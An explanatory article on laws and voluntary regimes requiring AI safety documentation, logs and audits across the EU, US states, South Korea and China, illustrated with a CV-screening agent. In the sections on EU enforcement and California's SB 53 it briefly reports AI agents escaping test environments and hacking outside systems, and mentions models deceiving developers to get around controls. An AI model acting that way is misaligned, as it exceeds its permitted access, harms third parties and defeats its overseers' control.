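# Mandatory safety documentation, logging and audit access for AI systems

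## What a mandatory safety baseline is

A mandatory safety baseline for artificial intelligence is a set of minimum duties that a law places on every AI developer, or every AI system, of a defined kind. Developers must document how they assessed and limited the risks of what they sell, their systems must automatically log what they do, and independent examiners must be able to inspect the documents and logs. Other industries have long had comparable duties. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, observes that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply.

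A law of this kind must first define what it regulates. A *model* is the trained component that takes in text or images and returns an output. According to Recital 97 of the European Union's AI Act, a model becomes a *system* only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. An *AI agent*, software that carries out a task through a series of actions, is normally a system because, as the European Commission notes, it typically contains at least one general-purpose model and some form of interface. The distinction matters because both the model and the added components shape behaviour. Each firm in the supply chain can add a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user input, and *Position is Power* (2025) points out that the other firms often do not know what those instructions are.

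A *developer* trains a model or puts an AI system on the market; EU law uses the word "provider". A *deployer* uses an AI system in its own work. One product can therefore have two developers, one for the model and one for the system. *General-purpose AI models*, a note by the law firm CMS, explains that EU duties may apply at both levels. An organisation can also change role without meaning to. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that a company that creates its own agent to sift CVs may become a provider with the full set of duties, even if it developed none of the underlying technology.

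### A CV-screening agent and the three firms behind it

Suppose a firm of 40 people (the vendor) sells an agent for screening job applications. The vendor rents access to a general-purpose model from a large developer. An employer with a vacancy uploads the job description and the applications. The vendor's software extracts each candidate's education and work history, sends them to the model with the vendor's instructions, turns the model's answer into a score out of 100, and ranks the candidates. The employer has set a cut-off of 70, and its recruiter reads only the applications above it.

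EU law counts this as a high-risk system, meaning an AI system used in a listed sensitive area or in the safety part of a regulated product. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says the list expressly includes CV screening. The Act calls the vendor a "downstream provider", which the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes as a provider that integrates an AI model into a system, whether the model is its own or another company's.

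The facts about this arrangement lie in three places:

| Fact | Model developer | Vendor | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's training data and internal test results | Holds them | Sees what the developer discloses | Sees what the developer discloses |
| Changes to the model behind a given version name | Knows them | Learns of those the developer announces | Seldom learns of them |
| The vendor's instructions, extraction step and scoring method | Receives the instructions, knows little of their use | Holds them | Usually gets a summary |
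| The cut-off score and other settings | Does not see them | Sees them if it hosts the software | Chooses them |
| Whom the employer interviewed and hired | Does not know | Seldom knows | Knows |
| Applicants' sex, ethnicity, age or disability | Does not know | Often has no reliable data | Holds some of it |

Suppose 400 men and 250 women apply over a year, and the agent passes 100 men (25%) and 45 women (18%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72. Under US guidelines on employee selection, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, so an American employer would have to show that its procedure is a business necessity. The employer is best placed to do this calculation, but it cannot find the cause, which may lie in the model, the vendor's instructions, the extraction step or the employer's own cut-off.

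Discrimination may also arise only when components are combined. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, reviewed research on AI hiring tools and three laws that govern them. They describe a CV parser, a ranking algorithm and an employer's threshold that each look unbiased alone but discriminate in combination. Employers are legally liable in such a case, yet they often receive only high-level summaries from vendors. Vendors, in turn, have limited information about how their tools perform once customers have configured them. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that even with full cooperation, no single party could audit the whole system. A literature review cannot establish that claim, and theirs leaves open what an outsider with access to all three firms could do.

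An organisation using an AI system may not know the system's risks, partly because of commercial secrecy. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds two other reasons: a supplier may be unaware that it has created a risk, and some risks appear only when several suppliers' components are used together. A duty to disclose helps with secrecy, but it cannot produce information that nobody has yet recorded.

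### Documentation, logs and audit access

An outsider learns from *documentation* what a developer intended and what it tested. A large model developer's main documents are a safety framework, which is its published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks across its models, and a model report on each release. For a system like the vendor's, the main document is the technical documentation, the file from which an authority can judge whether the system meets its legal requirements. The vendor's file might report a test on past applications in which women passed at 0.93 times the rate of men. An outsider would still need records of use to tell whether the employer ran the tested version in March and kept the recommended cut-off, and access to tell whether the vendor ran the test at all. Sharma and Molamohammadi find that regulators mostly verify compliance from documents and audit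 reports, and seldom from the system itself.

A *log* is an automatic, time-stamped record of events in a system's operation. For hiring tools, Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend logging the system version behind each screening decision, the settings and thresholds in force, the date of every vendor update, and any manual override. Such a log could show an employer that a rejected candidate scored 64 against a cut-off of 70, two days after an update, but not whether 64 was a mistake. That depends on what the score was meant to measure and how accurate the vendor had found it to be, which belong in the documentation. Logs are also held by the firms that have the most to lose from them, so a log that outsiders may not read mainly protects the firm that holds it.

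*Audit access* is the access an outside examiner is given to models, documents, logs and staff. The examiner can rerun the vendor's test, compare the documentation with the logs, and ask an engineer about any discrepancies. Without logs, an examiner who arrives in June can test only the June system. Vendors may not have kept the March version, and employers may not have recorded their settings. Without documentation, the examiner has nothing definite to check. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company whose only claim is "we thought about safety before deploying this system", which an auditor could confirm without helping anyone. They also say that an audit of a firm that builds on someone else's frontier model is fully credible only if that model has been audited too, which matters for small vendors.

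In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) use the term "reviewability" for rigorous documentation together with access to system logs. They include it in their definition of auditability, the capacity of a system to undergo independent assessment. On that view, documentation and logging are preconditions of the audit, and a legislator who drops either one to save money also weakens the audit.

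### Evaluation, audit and certification

In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the US nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) complains that people often use "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, which leaves them expecting different things from the same exercise.

An *evaluation* is a test of what a model or system can do or tends to do. Someone might give the screening agent a thousand pairs of CVs that differ only in the candidate's name and measure the gap in scores. The vendor can run that test itself. An *audit* is an independent check of a company's claims and practices against a stated standard, using evidence that the public cannot see. Here the auditor would ask whether the vendor ran the paired-CV test on the version it sells, whether the test was a sensible one, and what the vendor did about the result. Audits usually contain evaluations, but a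 good score on an evaluation says nothing about whether a company reports its bad scores. (Companies also run "internal audits" with their own staff. These can improve a product, though Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard them as credible or independent.)

*Certification* is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a standard. According to Data Protection Report, the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess it, or have an accredited outside organisation known as a notified body do so, then declare conformity and affix the CE mark, the EU's general sign of product compliance. A CE mark on a hiring tool therefore does not necessarily mean that anyone outside the vendor has examined it. Certificates can also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as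 the company changes the model or the software around it. They propose attaching conditions to each finding and withdrawing it when those conditions no longer hold. They separately use assurance levels to grade how much confidence an audit deserves.

### What "mandatory" and "default" add

Large developers already do much of this voluntarily, publishing safety documents and letting selected outsiders test their models. According to Brundage and colleagues, outsiders usually get this access through a custom contract. The public rarely sees its terms, and the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A mandatory duty removes the developer's option to decline or stop. It also changes the competitive position of firms that would have cooperated anyway. Audits always cost money, so if only some companies undergo them, the careful ones spend more than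 rivals who make similar claims.

A *baseline requirement* applies by default to everyone in its class, without case-by-case negotiation. This matters most to parties with no bargaining power. A 40-person vendor, for example, lacks the leverage to demand test records from a developer thousands of times its size. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how model suppliers can impose opaque or non-negotiable terms that disclaim responsibility and leave downstream firms with the legal risk.

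A mandatory duty can fail to cover the party that holds the relevant information. For example, New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires employers to obtain bias audits but places no duty on vendors, who can decline to take part by citing trade secrets, according to Sharma and Molamohammadi.

A default requires someone to define which systems it covers. US state laws do this by computing power, and reserve the term *frontier model* for a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU classifies systems mainly by use, and the distinctions can be fine. In the Commission's draft guidelines, as Data Protection Report summarises them, software that ranks candidates is high-risk, whereas a parser that only extracts information from CVs may qualify for an exemption. The vendor's agent does both, and adding a human reviewer does not take it out of the high-risk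 class.

### Three kinds of dependence

It is hard to say whether such a baseline would make customers, governments and the public less dependent on a few developers, because "dependent" can describe several different conditions.

*Reliance on developers' word* means having no evidence about a system's safety except what its maker says. It is widespread. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records public information on 30 prominent general-purpose agents as of the end of 2025. It found no information for 135 of the 240 safety entries, and only four of the agents came with safety evaluations specific to the agent. A company may have run safety tests without disclosing them, so a customer cannot tell from a blank entry whether it tested anything.

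*Market concentration* is the extent to which a few firms supply most of a market. Nearly all of the 30 agents ran on three model families: GPT, Claude and Gemini. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites market surveys that put Anthropic's share of business spending on language models at 40% in 2025, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%. Economists often summarise such shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares, which equals 1 for a monopoly. These three firms alone contribute 0.40² + 0.27² + 0.21² ≈ 0.28, about what three or four equal firms would produce. In 2023, OpenAI led with 50% and Anthropic had 12%. Although the lead had changed hands by 2025, the three firms' combined share rose from 69% to 88%.

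Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, instead measure concentration using publicly reported business ties between AI companies. The best-connected tenth of companies account for about 80% of those ties, and concentration has broadly risen even as more companies have entered. Their index for ties that concern models is only 0.036. This does not conflict with the earlier figure, because their index counts relationships rather than money, and they expect that weighting by revenue would show more concentration.

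*Difficulty of changing supplier* is a separate matter. In the surveys behind *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, 11% of business teams had changed model supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from a supplier they already used. Some teams may have stayed because they were satisfied, but switching also takes work. The vendor's instructions are tailored to one model, so it would have to rewrite them for another and repeat its tests. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) reports that suppliers retire models often enough to force a migration roughly every 12 months, so a vendor has to do some of this work even if it stays with its supplier. Freely downloadable models don't remove the difficulty either. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) distinguishes access to a model from the ability to reuse one's experience with a different model. A downloaded copy secures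 access, but test routines and know-how may still fit only that model family. A large enough price gap can outweigh these difficulties. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) mentions a startup, Lindy, that reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to the cheaper DeepSeek.

Documentation, logs and audits directly affect how much others must rely on developers' word. That problem is separate from market concentration and the difficulty of switching suppliers, since a monopolist could publish everything and admit every auditor, while twenty interchangeable suppliers could all go unchecked. The effect of these measures on concentration and switching is indirect and could be good or bad. For example, a test file that lets an employer compare two vendors might cost more to produce than a 40-person firm can afford.

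## Laws that already require records or audits

No AI law in force in December 2026 requires the same company to document its risks, log what its systems do and give an independent auditor access. The EU AI Act comes closest, but only for high-risk systems, and those duties do not begin until December 2027. An Illinois law will require yearly independent audits of the largest developers from 2028, but it does not require them to keep logs. The EU's rules for general-purpose models, California's frontier law, and statutes in South Korea and China already bind companies, but they mostly require documents.

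### High-risk systems in the EU

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) lists the areas in which the AI Act treats a system as high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. This classification does not depend on the size of the model or its maker. A provider in one of these areas must keep technical documentation, build the system to log events automatically, and carry out a conformity assessment before selling it. Providers of hiring tools do this assessment themselves.

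The duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), entered into force and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as the CV-screening agent, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product such as a medical device. The stated reason for the delay is that many of the technical standards and guidelines companies would follow are still unfinished. The law firm White & Case advises clients that the extra time does not materially reduce the work.

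The delay also widens a gap in coverage. Under Article 111 of the Act, the duties apply to a system already on the market when they begin only if its design changes significantly afterwards (systems that public authorities use have a separate, later deadline). A vendor that launches its screening agent before December 2027 and does not change it could therefore remain exempt. Few vendors can leave an agent unchanged for long, because suppliers keep retiring the underlying models, but a vendor and a regulator could easily disagree about whether replacing the model is a significant change in design.

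National market surveillance authorities enforce these rules. They can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, except that small firms face whichever is lower. The maximum fine is therefore €180,000 for a small vendor with a turnover of €6 million and €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. The amending regulation moved supervision of certain systems that a model developer builds on its own model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. Different authorities might therefore supervise a hiring agent from a large model developer and a rival agent from a 40-person vendor, even though the same rules apply to both.

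### General-purpose models in the EU

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. For models already on sale when this duty began, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess risks and report serious incidents, among other duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, but may argue that the model is an exception.

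For the first year the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can fine a developer just for refusing access for an evaluation. These powers do not amount to routine audits, so a developer might go for years without an outside examination if the Commission never started one.

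The Commission may soon use these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026, in a story relayed by Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The plan faces a legal difficulty because the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue this exemption covers the companies' tests. If they are right, EU law places few limits on a developer at the stage when its newest models are least understood.

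#### The legal status of the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission. Signing is voluntary, but developers that decline must show the Commission another adequate means of complying. Those that sign may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until official European standards exist.

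Signing the Code gives a company less protection than complying with a harmonised European standard, because only the standard creates a presumption that the company has met the law. The Commission cannot fine a signatory merely for breaking a commitment in the Code. It has to show that the company infringed the Act, though it takes Code commitments into account when it sets the fine. A developer can refuse to sign, but it then has to persuade the regulator by other means that it complies with the Act.

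### Which models cross the computing thresholds

EU law and the American state laws both use training computation as a stand-in for how capable, and so how dangerous, a model might be. A developer can estimate it in advance. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of training tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). The 6 is made up of about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. For a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens,

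6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

That is just above the 10^26 line in California, New York and Illinois, and twelve times the EU's 10^25.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The EU would presume that the model poses systemic risk, but its developer would have no obligations for it under the three state laws, however rich the company was. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the same number of tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds, so only the EU's basic duties for general-purpose models would apply.

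Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and *N* should then count only those. A trillion-parameter model that uses 100 billion at a time would need 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train on 20 trillion tokens, so it would fall below the American laws' threshold but still come under the EU's presumption. New York and Illinois both count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, so a model with an initial run of 8 × 10^25 operations and 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and crosses their threshold.

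Outsiders can seldom check these calculations because the leading developers rarely publish parameter and token counts. A regulator therefore first has to learn from the developer whether the law applies to a model at all. This hardly matters for the biggest companies, which are clearly covered, but it matters more for a developer near the threshold, which has a reason to keep its count low.

The CV-screening firm, which trains nothing, is far below the threshold. If it fine-tuned the trillion-parameter model on 100 million tokens from old job applications, that would take 6 × 10^12 × 10^8 = 6 × 10^20 operations, one 200,000th of the original training. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification used more than about a third of the original computation, which here would be 4 × 10^25 operations. New York's definition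 counts the computing power that the person in question has used or intends to use. Illinois's wording is looser, because it counts the original run together with later modifications and does not plainly say whose computation is included. Read literally, it could make anyone who fine-tunes a frontier model a frontier developer, although that can hardly have been the intention. A 40-person firm would in any case have too little revenue to face the heavier duties.

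So the vendor will have a full set of high-risk duties in the EU but none under the American frontier laws. Even its supplier's duties under those laws would do little to help a rejected applicant, because the laws concern "catastrophic risk", which does not include unfair hiring. The term means a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

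### California, New York and Illinois

#### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois later copied much of it, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws. All three require frontier developers, who train a model above the threshold, to publish a basic report on each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers, who together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

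Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Developers must describe in their frameworks how they use outside assessors, but Latham & Watkins point out that each company defines this commitment for itself and that no audit is required.

SB 53's first year has exposed a weakness in its reporting duty. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *ASSURE Act* (2026), a page from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office introducing a bill to strengthen SB 53, says it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met the reporting threshold, and that much of what the public knows comes from companies' voluntary statements. The page advocates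 for the bill, but the wording of later statutes, which closely follow California's, supports its point. Under that wording, a serious break-in that hurts nobody can fall outside all four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them involve actual death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

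#### New York's RAISE Act

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies from 1 January 2027 to frontier models developed, deployed or operated in the state. It exempts academic research at accredited colleges there. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, keep a public list of large frontier developers and write detailed rules. Large developers must register with the office every two years and share its running costs. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to register.

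The New York State Senate's first version of the *RAISE Act* refers to an audit report in its definitions. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) explains that developers would have had to hire outside auditors to verify their compliance and report every year to the Attorney General. After objections about the cost and effectiveness of audits, legislators removed the audit requirement before both chambers passed the bill in June 2025. The week the bill passed, a policy working group in California recommended third-party audits in its final report.

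The legislature removed two more provisions after passing the bill in June. One would have forbidden a developer to release a model that the developer itself had determined created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The other would have extended the bill to some smaller models that a developer trains to imitate a frontier model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the text with one close to California's.

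The office may consider further "reporting or publication requirements" by regulation. That wording probably doesn't cover a duty to hire an auditor, and some legislators evidently think the state needs a new statute. Smith Moses (2026), a site that tracks bills, lists a bill that Senator Gounardes introduced in May 2026 to require third-party verification of developers' compliance. The bill was still in committee in July.

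#### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois is the first American state to require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reported the signing on the 6th, though Latham & Watkins date it to 7 July and the statute carries no signing date.

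The Act takes effect in stages. From 1 January 2027, frontier developers must publish reports on new models and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large frontier developers must also register every year from that date. The duty to publish and follow a safety framework starts on 1 January 2028. The yearly audit requirement starts on the same date, but a company that becomes a large frontier developer later gets 90 days from that point.

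Latham & Watkins describes the required audit as covering compliance with the whole Act, but the text published by the Illinois General Assembly requires only an audit of compliance with "this Section", meaning Section 10. That section contains the safety framework, the model reports, the ban on misleading statements and the periodic summaries of risks from internal use. Incident reports to the state, registration and whistleblower protections are in other sections. An auditor would therefore check whether a developer followed its own written incident procedure, because the framework must contain one, but would have no statutory duty to check whether the developer reported the incident to the state within 72 hours. The narrower audit still covers the most important matter, because Section 10 requires a developer to follow its framework as well as publish it.

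#### What the state penalties can reach

In New York and Illinois, the penalties cover fewer developers than the duties do. Both states let the Attorney General seek the $1 million and $3 million penalties only from large frontier developers. A start-up that has trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and has $50 million in revenue must publish the basic model report and report incidents, but the Attorney General could not seek these penalties if it did neither. Both statutes also rule out private lawsuits for violations.

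The fines are small for the companies that the clauses do cover. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue risks at most $3 million for each repeated violation in Illinois, compared with $300 million under the EU's 3% rule. The gap could be narrower if a firm violates a state law many times at once. Companies that obey these laws are probably more concerned about their reputation, and about how a public finding could hurt them in other lawsuits, than about the fine.

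The New York and Illinois laws are stricter than the EU's in that a large developer can be penalised just for breaking its own safety framework, whereas breaking the EU's Code is not in itself an offence. This lets courts enforce a company's promises, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little. The statutes list the topics a framework must address and leave the developer to set the thresholds and safeguards.

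### South Korea and China

South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust took effect on 22 January 2026 and combines the two European approaches in a lighter form. Article 32 requires developers of very large systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and to submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The decree under the Act sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Article 34 requires companies that supply "high-impact" AI, a category that includes hiring, to manage risks and keep records of their safety measures. The ministry can fine a company up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) for ignoring an order to correct poor documentation, but not for the poor documentation itself. It has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

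China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to systems developed without being offered to that public. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Article 19 requires providers to cooperate with inspections and explain the source, scale and type of their training data. Separately, the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. The Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies enforce the Measures with warnings, correction orders and suspension of the service, and can impose fines under other laws.

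The Chinese rules give officials wide access, but customers and the public learn very little from inspections that a government department conducts for its own purposes. A foreign buyer of a Chinese model still has to rely on the maker's claims or run its own tests.

### Federal bills and the pre-emption of state law

The United States has no federal statute of this kind. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. MLex (2026), a legal news service, reported in September that the administration was facing criticism for keeping the details private.

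Congress could also stop the states from acting. *Pre-emption* is the displacement of state law by a federal statute, and two proposals include it:

- The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July 2026, would require transparency and third-party audits of frontier developers. It would override state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on the same subjects. It had not advanced by 10 September, according to MLex, and it lapses if the present Congress ends in early January without passing it.
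- The Great American AI Act exists only as a discussion draft. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that it would create a federal framework and override state and local laws specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years after enactment. In December nobody had formally introduced it.

The FRONTIER Act would replace Illinois's state audit with a federal one, while the discussion draft might suspend the state audit for a time. If Congress enacted the draft in mid-2027, for example, its three-year period would run until mid-2030 and cover the first two years of Illinois audits. Whether the draft suspended those audits would depend on what the federal framework required and on whether a court regarded an audit of safety practices as regulation of model development.

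Illinois and New York also let developers follow some federal rules in place of state ones when federal law does not override the state law. Illinois allows a developer to follow a designated federal rule instead of the state Act only if that rule requires substantially equivalent independent audits. New York accepts a federal substitute only for incident reporting. A voluntary federal review would not meet either state's conditions.

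Supporters of a single national law say that separate state rules multiply costs and confuse standards. BSA, a software trade association, made this complaint about SB 813 and AB 1405, which California's governor signed in September 2026. The two laws set up a framework for independent assessors and a state register of AI auditors, but they don't require developers to hire either. OpenAI and Anthropic backed both laws and the Illinois Act while continuing to press for federal standards. So far there is little evidence of costly fragmentation among the frontier laws. California, New York and Illinois use the same thresholds and nearly the same definitions, and Latham & Watkins expect that developers already complying in the first two states will need only modest adjustments for Illinois, apart from its audit requirement. The complaint would be stronger if several states adopted different audit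 rules. An analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organisation, told MLex to expect more states to follow California in 2027.

### California's Assure Act proposal

On 7 December 2026, the first day of California's legislative session, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a much more demanding bill, AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. It would need approval from both chambers and the governor to become law.

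AB 1 would require developers to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk both before using it internally and before releasing it. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers, whereas in Illinois the company selects and pays its auditor. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk, and the definition of an incident would expand to cover the past summer's losses of control. According to Newsweek, the state's Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release.

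The bill would also change which developers count as large. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan puts the threshold at more than $100 million a year in spending on frontier AI research and development, instead of $500 million in revenue. This would cover a well-funded laboratory that trains a very capable model but sells almost nothing, which has no framework duty under the present laws. Spending is a better guide than revenue to whether a company can afford to comply, although it may be harder for outsiders to verify.

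A companion bill from State Senator Josh Becker, SB 27, would require monthly reports, subject to independent verification, on how developers divide their computing power among risk reduction, research and serving customers. It was also introduced only in December. According to Newsweek, the Great American AI Act could conflict with some of California's proposed rules on testing and controlling development if Congress adopted it as drafted.

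### The enacted laws compared

The table covers enacted laws only. "Large developer" means a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Regime | Coverage | Documentation | Logs | Audit | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Systems in listed uses, and safety components of regulated products | Technical documentation | Automatic event logs | Conformity assessment, often by the provider itself | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for product safety components | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher (lower for small firms) |
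| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All such models; extra duties presumed above 10^25 operations | Model documentation; risk assessment for systemic-risk models | No general duty | None routinely; the Commission may evaluate | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, above 10^26 operations | Model reports; safety framework from large developers | None | None | 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million |
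| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, above 10^26 operations | Model reports; safety framework from large developers | None | None | 1 January 2027 | Large developers: up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, above 10^26 operations | Model reports; safety framework from large developers | None | Yearly and independent, for large developers | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | Large developers: up to $1 million, then $3 million |
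| South Korea, AI Framework Act | Systems from 10^26 operations; "high-impact" uses | Risk assessment results; records of safety measures | No express duty | None; the ministry may investigate | 22 January 2026 | Up to 30 million won, after a grace period |
| China, generative AI measures | Generative AI services for the public | Security assessment and algorithm filing for influential services | Network logs for six months, under the Cybersecurity Law | Government inspection | 15 August 2023 | Warnings, correction orders, suspension; fines under other laws |

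## Voluntary commitments and standards, and how far companies follow them

Until the Illinois audit duty begins in 2028, an outside auditor can examine a frontier developer in the United States only if the company agrees. Developers have made such agreements since 2023, in pledges to governments, under technical standards and in guidance they write together. They have usually published something, but often late or with little content, and at least one has withdrawn a promise that looked likely to become expensive.

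### The White House and Seoul pledges

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Nine more joined over the following year. The companies promised to have both staff and outsiders attack new models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to publish a report on the capabilities and limitations of each significant release. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than the best then available, and the White House assigned nobody to check whether companies kept them.

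At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. Each company would define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. This is the strongest promise in any voluntary instrument. The commitment on outside checks was much weaker, since companies only had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in their risk assessments.

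Neither pledge mentions logs, probably because the drafters were thinking about what a new model might be able to do rather than about recording what a particular system did.

### Two management standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (describe the system and whom it could affect), measure (test it) and manage (act on the results). An organisation that follows it documents its decisions, monitors the system in use, and brings in independent assessors or staff who did not build the system. NIST issues no certificates, so the 40-person vendor of the CV-screening agent can say it follows the framework without anyone checking.

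An organisation can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. An accredited certifier inspects how the organisation manages its AI work and returns for yearly checks. The standard's list of controls includes technical documentation and event logs, which the organisation should keep at least while the system is in use. The organisation may omit a control if it can justify doing so.

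An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier examines the vendor's management process. In principle, a vendor could test its agent for sex bias on schedule, find that women pass at 0.72 times the rate of men, record a decision to accept this, and keep its certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 is also not a harmonised European standard, so a certified vendor is not presumed to comply with the AI Act.

### The Frontier Model Forum's guidance

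The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, has published guidance on outside assessments of frontier models. An assessor may repeat or review the developer's own tests (which the Forum calls confirmation), test the same safety claims with its own methods (robustness), or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks (supplementation). An assessor who only supplies expertise has not checked the developer's work. A company that reports working with outside biologists, for example, may have had them review its conclusions or only help write its test questions.

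Repeating a test can require a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. The Forum concedes that this is often difficult. It describes practices that its members use or have considered, and says that prescribed standards do not yet exist. Developers decide when to involve an assessor and how thorough the assessment should be.

### The US government's voluntary review

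*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order of 2 June 2026, began a narrow federal review of AI models. In it, President Trump told agencies to build a classified process for measuring how good the models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order sets no minimum period and cannot be read as authorising compulsory licensing.

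A draft that Trump declined to sign in May would have allowed up to 90 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). PBS News' *Trump signs executive order* quotes Trump as saying he rejected the draft because he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

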